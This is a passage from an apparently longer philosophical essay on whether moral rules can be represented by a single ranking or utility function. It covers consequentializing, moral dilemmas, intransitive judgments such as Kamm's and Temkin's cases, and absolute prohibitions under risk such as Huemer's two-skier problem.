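The rules don't fully determine the ranking. Going and telling must come first, and doing neither must be better than telling without going. But going unannounced could be better than doing neither, worse than telling without going, between the two, or tied with either, so five rankings satisfy the three rules. The tolerance test picks the one in which going unannounced ties with doing neither, because that ranking places no situation lower than the rules require.

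If we read the rules as preferences that hold when all else is equal, only one ranking is left. *CP-nets* (2011) has an example with the same structure. A diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with the fish soup, and red wine with the vegetable soup. From best to worst, the ranking must be fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, vegetable with white. The middle two both have red wine, so the diner prefers the one with fish soup. Similarly, in Chisholm's case, going unannounced is better than doing neither, because both involve not telling the neighbours.

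Preferences of this kind always have a ranking if their dependencies don't run in a circle. Here, the preferred wine depends on the soup, but the preferred soup doesn't depend on the wine. Suppose instead that someone wants their scarf to match their coat, but wants their coat to contrast with their scarf. In a red coat and red scarf, they would rather have a blue coat. In a blue coat and red scarf, they would rather have a blue scarf. Then they want a red coat again, and then a red scarf, which returns them to the start.

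Circular dependencies can also be harmless, as when someone wants the scarf to match the coat and the coat to match the scarf. But *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) proves that deciding whether a ranking exists for conditional preferences in general is NP-complete, so no fast method can work in every case unless P = NP.

A rule about what to do after a violation can look like an exception. "Do not kill, but if you kill, do it gently" has the same form as "keep your promises, but in an emergency, break them". But a gentle murderer has done wrong, while Ruth does no wrong by breaking her promise in an emergency. Parent separates the two cases by asking whether you could still obey the general rule when the specific one applies. Ruth could still keep her promise in an emergency, so the specific rule can override the general one. Anyone the rule about gentle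 killing applies to has already broken the rule against killing, so the specific rule doesn't override the general one.

The utilities don't show this difference. In the table for the emergency rules, breaking the promise has a utility of 2 whether Ruth does it to deal with an emergency or for no reason. To tell which act was wrong, we have to compare each act's utility with those of the other options Ruth had at the time.

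### Conflicts that the rules don't settle

The test puts the more specific rule first, so Ruth's rule for emergencies comes before her rule about promises, because emergencies are a special case of the situations in which she has made a promise. Often neither rule is more specific. For example, Ruth may have one rule to go to her brother when he is in trouble and another to go to her sister when her sister is in trouble, and both may call on the same night.

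These two rules pass the test because usually only one sibling is in trouble. When both are, the rules can be satisfied by a ranking that puts the brother first, one that puts the sister first, or one that ties them. Goldszmidt and Pearl discuss a similar case in which Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. If we accept only what is true in every ranking that satisfies the rules, we can't tell whether someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican is a pacifist.

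The scoring method from the emergency example gives all three of Ruth's options the same score, which is a poor result. If she helps either sibling, she violates one rule from the first round. If she stays at home, she violates both, but only the last-removed rule counts, so helping neither sibling scores as well as helping one. Boutilier points out this drawback and mentions that there are also ways to count the violations. Counting them would make staying at home the worst option, but helping her brother and helping her sister would still tie.

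Ruth can settle the question by giving the rules different strengths. In the 1996 version of the test, violating a stronger rule carries a larger penalty, so she goes to her brother if the rule about him is stronger. Goldszmidt and Pearl prove that adding strengths never makes a consistent set of rules inconsistent, and that when a specific rule conflicts with a more general one, the specific rule takes priority whatever their strengths. So Ruth's exception for emergencies still holds, however strongly she feels about promises in general.

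Ruth might also leave the choice open, so that her preferences have a gap. This can give her conflicting obligations. In *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, Goble (2003) proves that complete and transitive rankings produce the standard logic of obligation, in which you can never be obliged both to do something and not to do it. Weaker preference relations allow such conflicts. Suppose you ought to do A if there is some situation in which you do A, and you also do A in every situation at least as good. If helping her brother and helping her sister are both better than staying at home, but Ruth can't compare them with each other, she ought to help her brother and she also ought to help her sister. If they tie, neither obligation holds, and she only has to help one of them.

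### Exceptions that nobody can list

All of these methods start from a finished list of rules, but Ruth doubted that she could finish hers. Väyrynen, in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, argues that a principle can allow for exceptions without listing them. If being a lie counts against a statement, some further property usually explains why. A hedged principle applies only when this property is present. Under a hedged principle about lying, you always have a reason not to tell a lie, provided that it has whatever property makes lying objectionable.

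The exceptions to a rule against lying depend on what makes lying objectionable. Väyrynen compares two simple theories. On the first, lying is objectionable because it undermines the useful practice of trusting what people say. On the second, it is objectionable because you owe the other person the truth. Players of the board game Diplomacy lie to each other constantly. The first theory allows this if the lies don't damage trust outside the game, and the second allows it if the players have agreed to a game that involves lying. If government agents want to know where your activist daughter is hiding, the second theory allows you to lie because you don't owe them the truth.

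Hedged principles can also handle exceptions to exceptions. A promise made under threat usually gives you no reason to keep it, but if someone threatened you to make you promise not to kill, you may well have one. Ruth's rule about emergencies where help has arrived is also an exception to an exception, but she had to write out each step. With a hedged principle, she would only have to ask whether the property that makes promises matter is present. But we would have to know what that property is to derive a ranking from the principle, and the principle doesn't specify it.

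Moral particularists, such as Jonathan Dancy, doubt that morality depends on principles. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Väyrynen thinks particularists could accept his account of exceptions, since it explains individual reasons without requiring any general principle. He also allows that the property behind a principle may itself have exceptions.

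Particularism doesn't rule out a utility function. Suppose a particularist judges each case in an endless list separately, and each case has two options that appear in no other case. As with Ruth's split outcomes, we can then fit any pattern of judgments by giving the option judged better in each case a utility of 1 and the other 0. There are uncountably many such patterns but only countably many finite lists of rules, because every list is a finite string of letters. Most of these patterns therefore have a ranking that no finite list of rules could state.

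Real people can distinguish only finitely many cases, so in principle a finite list could always describe their judgments, but it might be extremely long. If twenty yes-or-no features could matter to a choice between two acts, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. Describing an arbitrary pattern of judgments about them takes about a million yes-or-no answers, and for most patterns no set of rules is much shorter. If people's actual judgments were that irregular, no one could know what a particularist would do in a new case without asking, but they are presumably more regular.

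## Moral theories that no single ranking can match

Philosophers have asked whether a single ranking can represent a whole moral theory, as we asked about Ruth's rules. On a consequentialist theory, you may do something if and only if no alternative has a better outcome, so a ranking of outcomes determines every verdict. Other theories seem different because they may, for example, forbid you to break a promise no matter how much good it would do. To *consequentialize* such a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism give the same verdicts. Some philosophers believe that every plausible theory can be consequentialized.

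### Building a ranking from verdicts

In 1993, James Dreier proposed treating whatever counts against an act in a moral theory as a bad feature of the act's outcome, where the outcome includes the act itself as well as its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies this method to the view that an act is right if it accords with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The matching ranking puts every outcome in which you break no commandment above every outcome in which you break one. If a theory prohibits promise-breaking absolutely, Dreier gives broken promises lexical priority, meaning that no amount of other good can outweigh one.

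Douglas Portmore describes a more general procedure. In each situation, we rank the outcomes of permissible acts above those of wrong ones. This produces comparisons for any theory that always permits something, but the comparisons from different situations may not form a single consistent ranking.

Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise, but only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep his promise. But if all three broken promises would be equally bad, two are worse than one, so a ranking based on how many promises are broken puts breaking his promise above keeping it. Treating each broken promise as worse doesn't change the ranking, because two would still be worse than one.

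| | Abe | Bert | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | Keeps his promise | Breaks his promise | Breaks his promise |
| Outcome 2 | Breaks his promise | Keeps his promise | Keeps his promise |

Ranking Outcome 1 higher matches what Abe should do, but not what Bert should do if he faces the same choice. Bert breaks his promise in Outcome 1, so by the same moral view he should choose Outcome 2. No single utility function u can match both verdicts, because it would need u(Outcome 1) > u(Outcome 2) for Abe and the reverse for Bert.

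The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking. Abe's ranking counts his own broken promises more heavily than other people's, and Bert's ranking does the same for Bert's promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a justification for this that doesn't depend on the verdict itself, namely that people have a special responsibility for what they do, so Abe has reason to care more about his own promise.

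Some moral views need even more rankings. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, considers a rule that forbids lying now, even to prevent many future lies, including your own. To match this rule, you need a new ranking each day, on which a lie told that day is far worse than one told later.

### Which theories have a matching ranking

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved exactly when one ranking is enough. A theory's verdicts are those of maximising exactly one complete ranking of outcomes if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

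- *Agent neutrality*: it gives every agent the same verdicts about the same options.
- *No dilemmas*: it always permits at least one option.
- *Dominance*: if it permits x and forbids y in one situation, it never permits y in any situation where x is available.

Any theory that maximises a ranking meets these conditions. The ranking is the same for everyone, and any finite set of options has at least one at the top. If the theory permits x and forbids y when both are available, then x ranks above y, so y can't be at the top of any set that contains x.

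To prove the converse, we build the ranking from pairs, counting x as at least as good as y if the theory permits x when x and y are the only options. This compares every pair, since the theory always permits something. If transitivity fails, we can find three options where x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, but z is strictly better than x. We then consider a choice among all three.

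1. When only x and z are available, the theory permits z and forbids x. By dominance, it also forbids x here.
2. If it permitted y here, it would permit y and forbid x, so by dominance it could never permit x beside y. But it does permit x when only x and y are available. So it forbids y.
3. By the same reasoning, if it permitted z here, it could never permit y beside z, but it does. So it forbids z.

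The theory would then forbid all three options, which contradicts the second condition. So the comparisons are transitive, and dominance ensures that they also give the right verdicts for larger sets of options. The ranking is unique, because any two different rankings disagree about some pair and so give different verdicts when only that pair is available.

The proof assumes that any finite set of outcomes could be someone's options, which Brown admits is unrealistic. It also yields a ranking rather than numbers. If there are uncountably many possible outcomes, a utility function can represent that ranking only if there is a countable set of benchmarks.

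Abe's duty to keep his promise violates agent neutrality. Brown argues that ranking pairs of an outcome and an agent does not restore a single ranking, even though it lets "Outcome 1, as Abe" and "Outcome 1, as Bert" have different places. Such a ranking would give everyone a shared goal that each achieves in a different way, like runners who all aim to win a race. But if one such ranking fits a theory's verdicts, many others do too. Nobody ever chooses between being Abe in one outcome and being Bert in another, so the verdicts don't determine how those pairs compare. He concludes that these theories give each of us something different to maximise.

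This matters if we want one utility function for morality, but much less if we want one for Abe, since his own ranking can match everything the theory tells him to do.

### Theories that violate dominance

Someone who thinks morality should not demand the best might accept this rule: you may choose any option whose total well-being is at least 80% of the highest total available. Here are Brown's two situations:

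| Option | First situation | Verdict | Second situation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Permissible | 100 | Permissible |
| B | 80 | Wrong | 80 | Permissible |
| C | 120 | Permissible | Not available | |
| D | Not available | | 60 | Wrong |

In the first situation the threshold is 96, so A passes and B fails. In the second it is 80, so both pass. No single utility function can match both situations, because it would have to rank A above B for the first and equal to B for the second. The theory assigns a number to every option, but it doesn't require choosing the highest-numbered one.

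Erna's manners violate dominance in the same way, since she may take the last apple only if there is also an orange.

Another violation comes from the idea that you may sacrifice your own interests even when this makes things worse overall. If you have one aspirin and a severe headache, you may give it to a stranger with a mild one. Theodore Sider proposed that an act is permissible if it produces either the most well-being in total or the most for everyone except you. Suppose there are only two people, and your options give these amounts of well-being:

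| Option | You | The other person |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 1 | 1 |
| Give | 0 | 1 |
| Keep | 1 | 0 |

If all three are available, you may share or give, but not keep. If you can only give or keep, the totals are equal and you may do either. So the theory permits giving in both situations but keeping only in the second.

Sider's theory uses two rankings, and an act is permissible if no alternative beats it on both. Portmore adapted it to permit favouring yourself as well. Suppose you own two painkillers and need both, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. One of his rankings counts only other people's well-being, and the other counts everyone's but multiplies yours by ten. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, giving the pills away scores 2 on both rankings, while taking them yourself scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second. Neither option beats the other on both,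 so you may do either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the number ten seems arbitrary.

Brown grants that theories like these fit a ranking with gaps, where some outcomes are incomparable, if you may choose any option that no alternative beats. Under the 80% rule, for example, an option beats only alternatives with less than 80% of its well-being. But the same verdicts fit several such rankings. If two different outcomes contain exactly the same well-being, you may choose either, whether the ranking treats them as tied or as incomparable. Brown counts this as a failure because he requires exactly one ranking. It is a success if we only want some way to represent the theory, although one utility function is not enough.

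Brown thinks these limits are good news for consequentialists. If every possible theory had a matching ranking, the claim that we should maximise the good would not rule any of them out.

### When every option is wrong

Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* describes David, who has forgetfully promised to telephone both his wife and a friend at exactly five o'clock. On some moral views, he acts wrongly whether he calls his wife, his friend, or neither. A theory that absolutely prohibits certain acts will produce moral dilemmas like this whenever someone can't avoid all of those acts.

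A ranking can show which of David's options is the least bad. But that option is at the top of the ranking, so if we treat whatever is at the top as permissible, we can't also call it wrong.

Martin Peterson suggested using a cycle instead. If A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, then every option has another that outranks it, so every option is wrong. No utility function can represent a cycle, and this approach also has an odd result for David. For both calls to be wrong, each must be outranked by another option. The two calls can't each outrank the other, so calling neither would have to outrank at least one of them, even though it breaks both promises.

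Suikkanen examines five other ways to produce dilemmas:

- *Gaps.* We could forbid any option that is not at least as good as every alternative. If David can't compare the two calls, both are then wrong.
- *Thresholds.* We could forbid any option whose outcome is not good enough, or not clearly better than the rest.
- *Two rankings.* We could permit only an option that is at the top of both. For David, one ranking might reflect what is best for his wife and the other what is best for his friend.
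- *A ranking that depends on what you do.* If David calls his wife, calling his friend becomes better, and if he calls his friend, calling his wife becomes better.
- *A different list of options.* We could revise what counts as an option in the first place.

All of these can produce dilemmas, but Suikkanen argues that they produce them in the wrong cases. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon threatens to give her 20 years of excruciating pain if you go. If keeping promises and avoiding harm were incomparable, this would be a dilemma, but clearly you should stay away. Or suppose someone has tricked you into pressing a button. If you let go, Timothy's arm will break, and if you don't, five billion people will die. If a broken arm falls below the threshold for a good enough outcome, both options are wrong. If an option must be clearly better than the rest to be permissible,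 it is wrong to choose either of two similar chocolate bars. If it must be best for everyone affected, it is wrong to buy any brand of soap, because the makers of each brand benefit most when you buy theirs.

We can adjust the gaps, thresholds or rankings in these methods until they produce dilemmas only where we expect them. But Suikkanen sees no reason for the adjustments except that they give the expected answer. A ranking built this way can't help us find out which situations are dilemmas.

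Brown's more basic objection to using gaps is that an option is one of the best if no other option is better, so a consequentialist has to permit it. Suppose I promise to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and take you to Salisbury Cathedral. You have no cause for complaint if you later learn that the cathedral can't be compared with Stonehenge, as long as nothing in Britain is more impressive than the cathedral.

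### Representing the reasons

Dietrich and List represent a moral theory by its reasons rather than by a ranking of outcomes. The representation specifies which properties of an option matter in each context and how sets of those properties compare. An option is permissible if its set of relevant properties weighs at least as much as that of every alternative.

Comparing properties handles the theories that no single ranking of outcomes can match. For the 80% rule, the only property that matters is having at least 80% of the well-being of every alternative, and having it outweighs lacking it. Option B lacks this property in the first situation and has it in the second. For Abe and Bert, the relevant property could be "the person choosing breaks a promise". Abe's choice has this property in Outcome 2 and Bert's has it in Outcome 1, so a single comparison of properties gives the right verdict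 for both. For dilemmas, we can specify that a set of properties that includes a rights violation doesn't weigh as much as anything, even itself. An act that violates someone's rights is then wrong even if there is no alternative.

These representations often include a ranking, but it ranks sets of properties rather than outcomes. We can number the sets and use the numbers to decide what to do once we know which properties each option has in its context.

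Like splitting outcomes, the method can represent any pattern of verdicts unless we limit which properties may count. With a fixed list of properties, some patterns still require intransitive comparisons. Dietrich and List are unsure whether many plausible moral theories require such comparisons.

### A promise, a rescue and crushed arms

Frances Kamm described a case in 1985 in which our moral judgments themselves seem to be intransitive. Muñoz (2019), in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, tells it roughly as follows. You have promised to meet a friend at a café. On the way, you pass a crumbling building and could save someone trapped inside, but both your arms would be crushed. Consider your options in pairs:

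- Save the person or do nothing: you may do either, because the sacrifice is so large.
- Save the person or keep your promise: you may do either, because a life is worth breaking a promise for.
- Keep your promise or do nothing: you must keep your promise.

No utility function can represent this case, even though it contains no cycle of strict preferences. If "you may do either" means that two options have the same number, saving has the same number as both of the others. Keeping the promise and doing nothing would then have the same number, and you could do either, but in this case you may not do nothing when you could keep the promise. The case also violates dominance. You may do nothing if the only other option is saving the person, but if all three options are available, you may save the person and may not do nothing.

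Joe Horton's variation adds a second person, whom you could also save without any further sacrifice. You may still do nothing, but if you sacrifice your arms, it seems wrong to save only one person. Saving only one is then wrong even though it is better than doing nothing, which is permissible. On a single ranking, a wrong option can never be above a permissible one.

Muñoz points out that making the scores vague doesn't solve this. Suppose each option gets a range of scores, and one option defeats another if its whole range is higher. The range for keeping the promise must lie above the range for doing nothing, and the range for saving two must lie above the range for saving one. If the range for doing nothing reaches at least as high as the range for saving one, you would have to keep your promise instead of saving one, which isn't required. Otherwise, you would have to save two instead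 of doing nothing, which isn't required either.

Two utility functions can match all of these judgments, if one option defeats another only when both functions rank it higher:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Save two | 4 | 2 |
| Save one | 3 | 1 |
| Keep the promise | 2 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 3 |

Both functions rank saving two above saving one and keeping the promise above doing nothing, but they disagree about every other pair. When all four options are available, you may therefore save two or keep the promise. Ruth's gap has the same pattern. She preferred the good table to the noisy one but had no preference between either table and helping her neighbour.

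Muñoz explains the judgments differently. Besides reasons, which count in favour of an act, you have prerogatives, which can make it permissible to do something else without counting in its favour. You must choose one option over another only if the reasons for it outweigh the other option's reasons and prerogative combined. Suppose the reasons for saving one person weigh 5, those for keeping your promise 2 and those for doing nothing 1, and that you have a prerogative of 10 to protect your arms. You don't have to save anyone instead of doing nothing, because 5 is less than 1 + 10, or instead of keeping your promise, because 5 is less than 2 + 10. But you must keep your promise instead of doing nothing, because 2 is more than 1 and the prerogative doesn't apply, since going to the café won't hurt your arms.

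The prerogative to do nothing has a weight of 10 against the rescue and zero against the promise, because only the rescue would injure you. Since its weight depends on the alternative, we can't add it to a score for doing nothing.

In a similar case from Dale Dorsey, you could beat up a stranger called Roy, take his money and use it either to save ten lives or to buy yourself a car. You could also leave him alone. Dorsey thinks that you may buy the car instead of saving the ten, and that you may either respect Roy's rights or save the ten, but that you may not beat Roy up for a car. Giving up the car is the same sacrifice whether you do it for Roy or for the ten. Muñoz suggests that your prerogative to serve your own interests covers refusing to help strangers but not violating someone's rights.

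### Does common sense contain a real cycle?

In Kamm's case, two of the three comparisons leave you free to choose. Willenken (2012), in *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality*, makes the stronger claim that very plausible moral principles generate sets of acts in which your reasons favour B over A, C over B, and yet A over C. He argues that almost anything we would recognise as commonsense morality generates such sets.

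Giving each agent a separate ranking doesn't help with such a cycle, because it arises within one person's reasons. Using two utility functions that have to agree doesn't help either, because each would have to rank B above A, C above B and A above C, which no utility function can do. If all three acts are available and you must always do what you have most reason to do, every act is wrong. Willenken concludes that we must give up either commonsense morality or some very plausible views about rationality.

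Two replies deny that the cycles are real. *Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* (2012) argues that they appear only if we use an idiosyncratic method, rather than a traditional one, to decide whether two acts are the same. Simkulet (2014), in *The Deontic Cycling Problem*, attributes them to incomplete descriptions of the cases. Both replies resemble our treatment of Maurice, whose cycle disappeared once we distinguished two ways of staying at home. They are convincing if we would have drawn the new distinctions anyway, but much less so if we draw them only to remove the cycle.

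### From a year of agony to a mild ache

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin constructed the best-known argument that "worse than" itself can form a cycle. Start with a year of agony. Compare it with pain that is slightly less intense but lasts three times as long. Most people think the longer pain is worse. Repeat this until only a mild ache is left. Here is a version with ten levels of pain, for someone who lives for an extremely long time:

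| Pain level | Years | Level × years | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 20,010 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 20,027 |
| 8 | 9 | 72 | 20,072 |
| 7 | 27 | 189 | 20,189 |
| 6 | 81 | 486 | 20,486 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,215 | 21,215 |
| 4 | 729 | 2,916 | 2,916 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 6,561 | 6,561 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 13,122 | 13,122 |
| 1 | 19,683 | 19,683 | 19,683 |

If each row is worse than the one before it, transitivity implies that the mild ache in the last row, which lasts nearly 20,000 years, is worse than the year of agony. Many people believe the opposite and would much rather have the ache.

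The last two columns measure how bad each pain is in two ways. The first multiplies the level by the number of years, which matches all nine steps but makes the ache worse than the agony. The second adds 20,000 to this product for any pain of level 5 or above. It makes the agony worse than the ache and matches every step except the one from level 5 to level 4. Any ranking must contradict at least one of the ten judgments, and this one contradicts only that step. But it is hard to believe that 729 years of pain at level 4 is better than 243 years at level 5 when every other step goes the other way.

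John Broome defends transitivity by appealing to the meaning of "better". It is the comparative of "good", as "taller" is of "tall", and he holds that all comparatives are transitive. If A is at least as tall as B and B is at least as tall as C, we know that A is at least as tall as C without measuring them. On this view, anyone who makes all ten judgments has made a mistake. Broome also distrusts our intuitions about very large quantities. Nobody can really imagine an ache that lasts 20,000 years, so the comparison between the agony and the ache may be the one to give up.

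Temkin replies that how good an outcome is may depend on what we compare it with. For example, when two pains are almost equally intense, we care mainly about how long they last, but when one is agony and the other is barely noticeable, we care most about intensity.

The judgments may also be less firm than they look. The threshold in the table could go at any of the nine steps, so suppose we have nine measures, one for each position. The agony is worse than the ache on all nine, and the judgment at any given step holds on eight of them. If we settle each comparison by majority, we get exactly Rachels and Temkin's cycle, although each measure gives a ranking without cycles. Someone who accepts a threshold but has no idea where it lies could therefore be fairly confident in each of the ten judgments, while knowing that they can't all be true.

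Dietrich and List try to keep the judgments in a similar example, inspired by Temkin's work. You can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose these options produce total well-being of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, respectively. You should help the 10,000 people rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000 people. But you should cure the one rather than help the billions, because it would be disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a very slight impairment.

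Dietrich and List treat disrespect as a relevant property that outweighs any of these totals. Helping the billions has this property only when you could cure the dying person instead. The comparisons between sets of properties are then transitive and give all three verdicts. They also imply that when all three options are available, you should help the 10,000, because helping the billions is disrespectful.

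This way of saving transitivity relies on Temkin's claim that an option's relevant properties depend on the alternatives. Even if Broome is right about "better", his argument also does not resolve Kamm's case, which concerns what you may do. Muñoz argues that permissibility is not a comparative like "taller", because it depends on both reasons and prerogatives.

### What a match would prove

Dreier holds that if a ranking gives the same verdicts as a moral theory, the two differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. He doubts that we have any idea of a good outcome that is independent of what we should choose.

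But theories can give the same verdicts for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a utilitarian with someone who believes that we should obey God and that God wills us to maximise happiness. They agree about every act. But if both became convinced that God wanted us to torture children for fun, only the believer would have to conclude that we should.

Other kinds of moral theory can use the same trick. A Kantian who thinks we must respect humanity could say that an act does so if and only if it maximises happiness, which would give a Kantian version of utilitarianism. So finding a ranking that matches a moral theory is no evidence that the ranking makes acts right.

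Schroeder argues that we can sometimes tell the difference from a theory's structure. In an example he takes from Robert Nozick, we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but must never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees and can be traded between beings, whereas the rule about human beings only divides acts into those that break it and those that don't. We can naturally call happiness "the good" on this theory and treat the rule as a limit on how we may pursue it. If we put both into a single ranking, we lose that distinction.

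Schroeder also notes that two popular arguments for consequentializing are incompatible. Portmore thinks a consequentialized theory is more plausible than the original because it combines the verdicts of common sense with the attractive idea that it is never wrong to bring about the best outcome. But if Dreier is right that the two are the same theory, neither can be more plausible than the other.

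In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) thinks that Portmore's project undermines itself. Suppose you could push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. To match the common verdict that this is wrong, the ranking must treat the killing as bad in itself, since pushing him saves more lives. Muñoz argues that judging acts by their outcomes is compelling to us only if we think that acting is nothing more than producing outcomes. On that view, there should be no basic difference between killing and letting die. So someone who insists on that difference loses this reason to be a consequentialist.

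Even in a theory that starts from a ranking of outcomes, the ranking alone doesn't settle what you should do. In an example from Frank Jackson, something wonderful will happen if you raise both arms, something dreadful if you raise only the left, and something acceptable if you raise neither. You could raise both, but you know that if you raise your left arm, you won't in fact raise the right. Philosophers who agree on how these outcomes rank still disagree about whether you should raise your left arm. Some say you should, because it is part of the best thing you could do, while others say you shouldn't, because it would lead to something dreadful.

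A match can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe that it explains anything. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own moral theory so that he can apply decision theory to it. He derives a ranking of outcomes from what the theory requires of people who know all the facts, then uses that ranking to work out what people should do when they don't. To do this, he has to decide how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as which is worse, and verdicts about cases without risk don't settle how much.

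## Absolute prohibitions when outcomes are uncertain

An absolute prohibition is a rule that no amount of other value can justify breaking. Suppose Ruth has an absolute prohibition against causing an innocent person's death. If she knows what each option will lead to, a utility function can represent this rule. We score everything else she cares about from 0 to 100, and subtract 1,000 if she causes such a death. Every outcome in which she breaks the rule then scores at most −900, which is lower than any outcome in which she keeps it, since those score at least 0.

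Now suppose an option brings a benefit of 20 but has a 1% chance of causing a death. The risk lowers its expected utility by 1% of 1,000, or 10, which leaves 10. Doing nothing scores 0, so Ruth should take the risk, even though under the same utilities she should never cause a certain death in exchange for a benefit.

A larger penalty shrinks the risks that a given benefit can outweigh, but it doesn't eliminate them. If the penalty for a death is 1,000,000, a 1% risk of death lowers expected utility by 10,000, which outweighs any smaller benefit. A one-in-a-million risk lowers it by only 1, so a benefit of 2 outweighs it. In general, with a penalty of V, a benefit of b outweighs any risk smaller than b/V, which is above zero for every finite V. The continuity axiom leads us to expect this.

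Even when outcomes are certain, the penalty works only because the other goods are capped at 100. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses the view that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. If every headache lowers utility by the same amount, however small, enough headaches will outweigh any finite penalty for a death.

### Infinite penalties

If a death carries an infinite penalty, so does any positive chance of one, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite. In an example from Martin Smith, a doctor can choose among three medicines for a disease that is fatal if untreated. All three cure it, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. Each medicine has an expected utility of minus infinity, and so does leaving the patient to die, so the doctor could choose any of the four options. An infinite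 penalty would also make two deaths no worse than one.

The lists of utilities from Hausner's theorem avoid these ties, and the third medicine comes out best. But with these lists, any difference in the chance of a death, however tiny, decides which option is better. Ruth may not drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, because she might kill someone on the way, and this would be true even if a million friends had headaches.

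### Setting a limit on risk

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how likely a violation must be before an absolute rule applies. If any chance is enough, the rule may forbid everything. For example, whatever you do today might break a promise you have forgotten, so an absolute rule against breaking promises would leave you with no permissible act. If the rule applies only when a violation is certain, it will almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

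We could try to limit the prohibition to something people can be sure of, such as their own intentions. A pilot may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians, but may know that he doesn't intend it to. Huemer replies that someone can intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. We would still have to decide how likely it must be that the person is innocent for the prohibition to apply.

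That leaves a limit between zero and certainty. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) contains the best-known objection to such a limit. In its example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting him, and you don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to kill him if he is doing it by accident, and that this rule applies when the chance of an accident is above 5%.

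Suppose there are two such skiers on separate slopes, each threatening ten people. Each has a 4% chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%,

so you may not shoot both.

Huemer argues that this violates the plausible principle that if you may do A whether or not you do B, and B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases where one act changes the effect of the other. If cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, you may cut the red wire only if you leave the blue one alone. In the skier case, the acts don't interact in this way.

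Huemer's version of the problem also covers theories on which some goods, rather than some duties, have absolute priority. Suppose an artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of help for people whose lives are barely worth living, but art takes priority only when the chance of producing a masterpiece is above 5%. You have $20,000 to give away, and two artists will each give up art unless you give them $10,000. With your support, each has a 4% chance of producing a masterpiece. Considered separately, each gift is a mistake, and the money should go to the poor. But supporting both artists has a 7.84% chance of producing a masterpiece, so you should support both.

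Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the same problem affects any theory that permits some risks and absolutely forbids others based only on an act's possible outcomes and their probabilities, not just theories that set a limit on probability. Such theories also can't rank forbidden options. If you must choose between a 20% and an 80% risk of killing someone, and both exceed the limit, the theory forbids them equally.

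### Replies to the two-skier problem

The simplest reply is to apply the limit to all your acts together, rather than to each one. Shooting one skier uses up most of your 5%, so you may not shoot the other. Huemer objects that this would shut down the courts. Suppose they convict people only when the chance of innocence is 0.005%, a thousandth of the limit. After 1,026 convictions, the chance that they have punished at least one innocent person passes 5%, and they would have to stop. If each juror counts only their own trials, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. A new juror could convict at 95% certainty, while one who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99%.

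Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the limit should apply to each potential victim separately. If the prohibition exists because of what an individual can object to, each skier can object only to their own 4% risk of being shot while innocent. Neither faces the combined risk of 7.84%, so you may shoot both. Courts can stay open too, because they impose only a small risk on any one innocent person.

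Under this reply, there is no absolute limit on how many people you may wrong, as long as the victims are chosen at random. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war, saving many more lives than are lost, either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. With a risk limit of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city, since each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%. The original problem also arises again if both risks fall on the same person.

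Lazar and Lee-Stronach answer the critics with orthodox expected utility theory in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019). As Martin Smith describes their approach, each further headache counts for less than the one before, so no number of headaches is as bad as a death. One headache might score −1, two −1½ and three −1¾, while a death scores −2. Black's *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (2020) likewise puts finite bounds on the value of lesser goods.

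Ruth's original utility function already worked this way, without a separate rule to set the risk limit. With other goods bounded at 100 and a penalty of 1,000, no benefit can justify a risk above 10%, but a large enough benefit can justify any smaller risk. Raising the penalty to 2,000 lowers the limit to 5%, as in the case of the skiers.

Suppose saving ten people is worth 90 and a 4% risk lowers utility by 80, so shooting one skier has an expected utility of 10. Shooting the second would lower utility by another 80 but add at most 10 in benefit, since the total benefit can't exceed 100. So you should shoot only one skier. This doesn't violate Huemer's principle, because whether you may shoot the second skier depends on whether you have shot the first.

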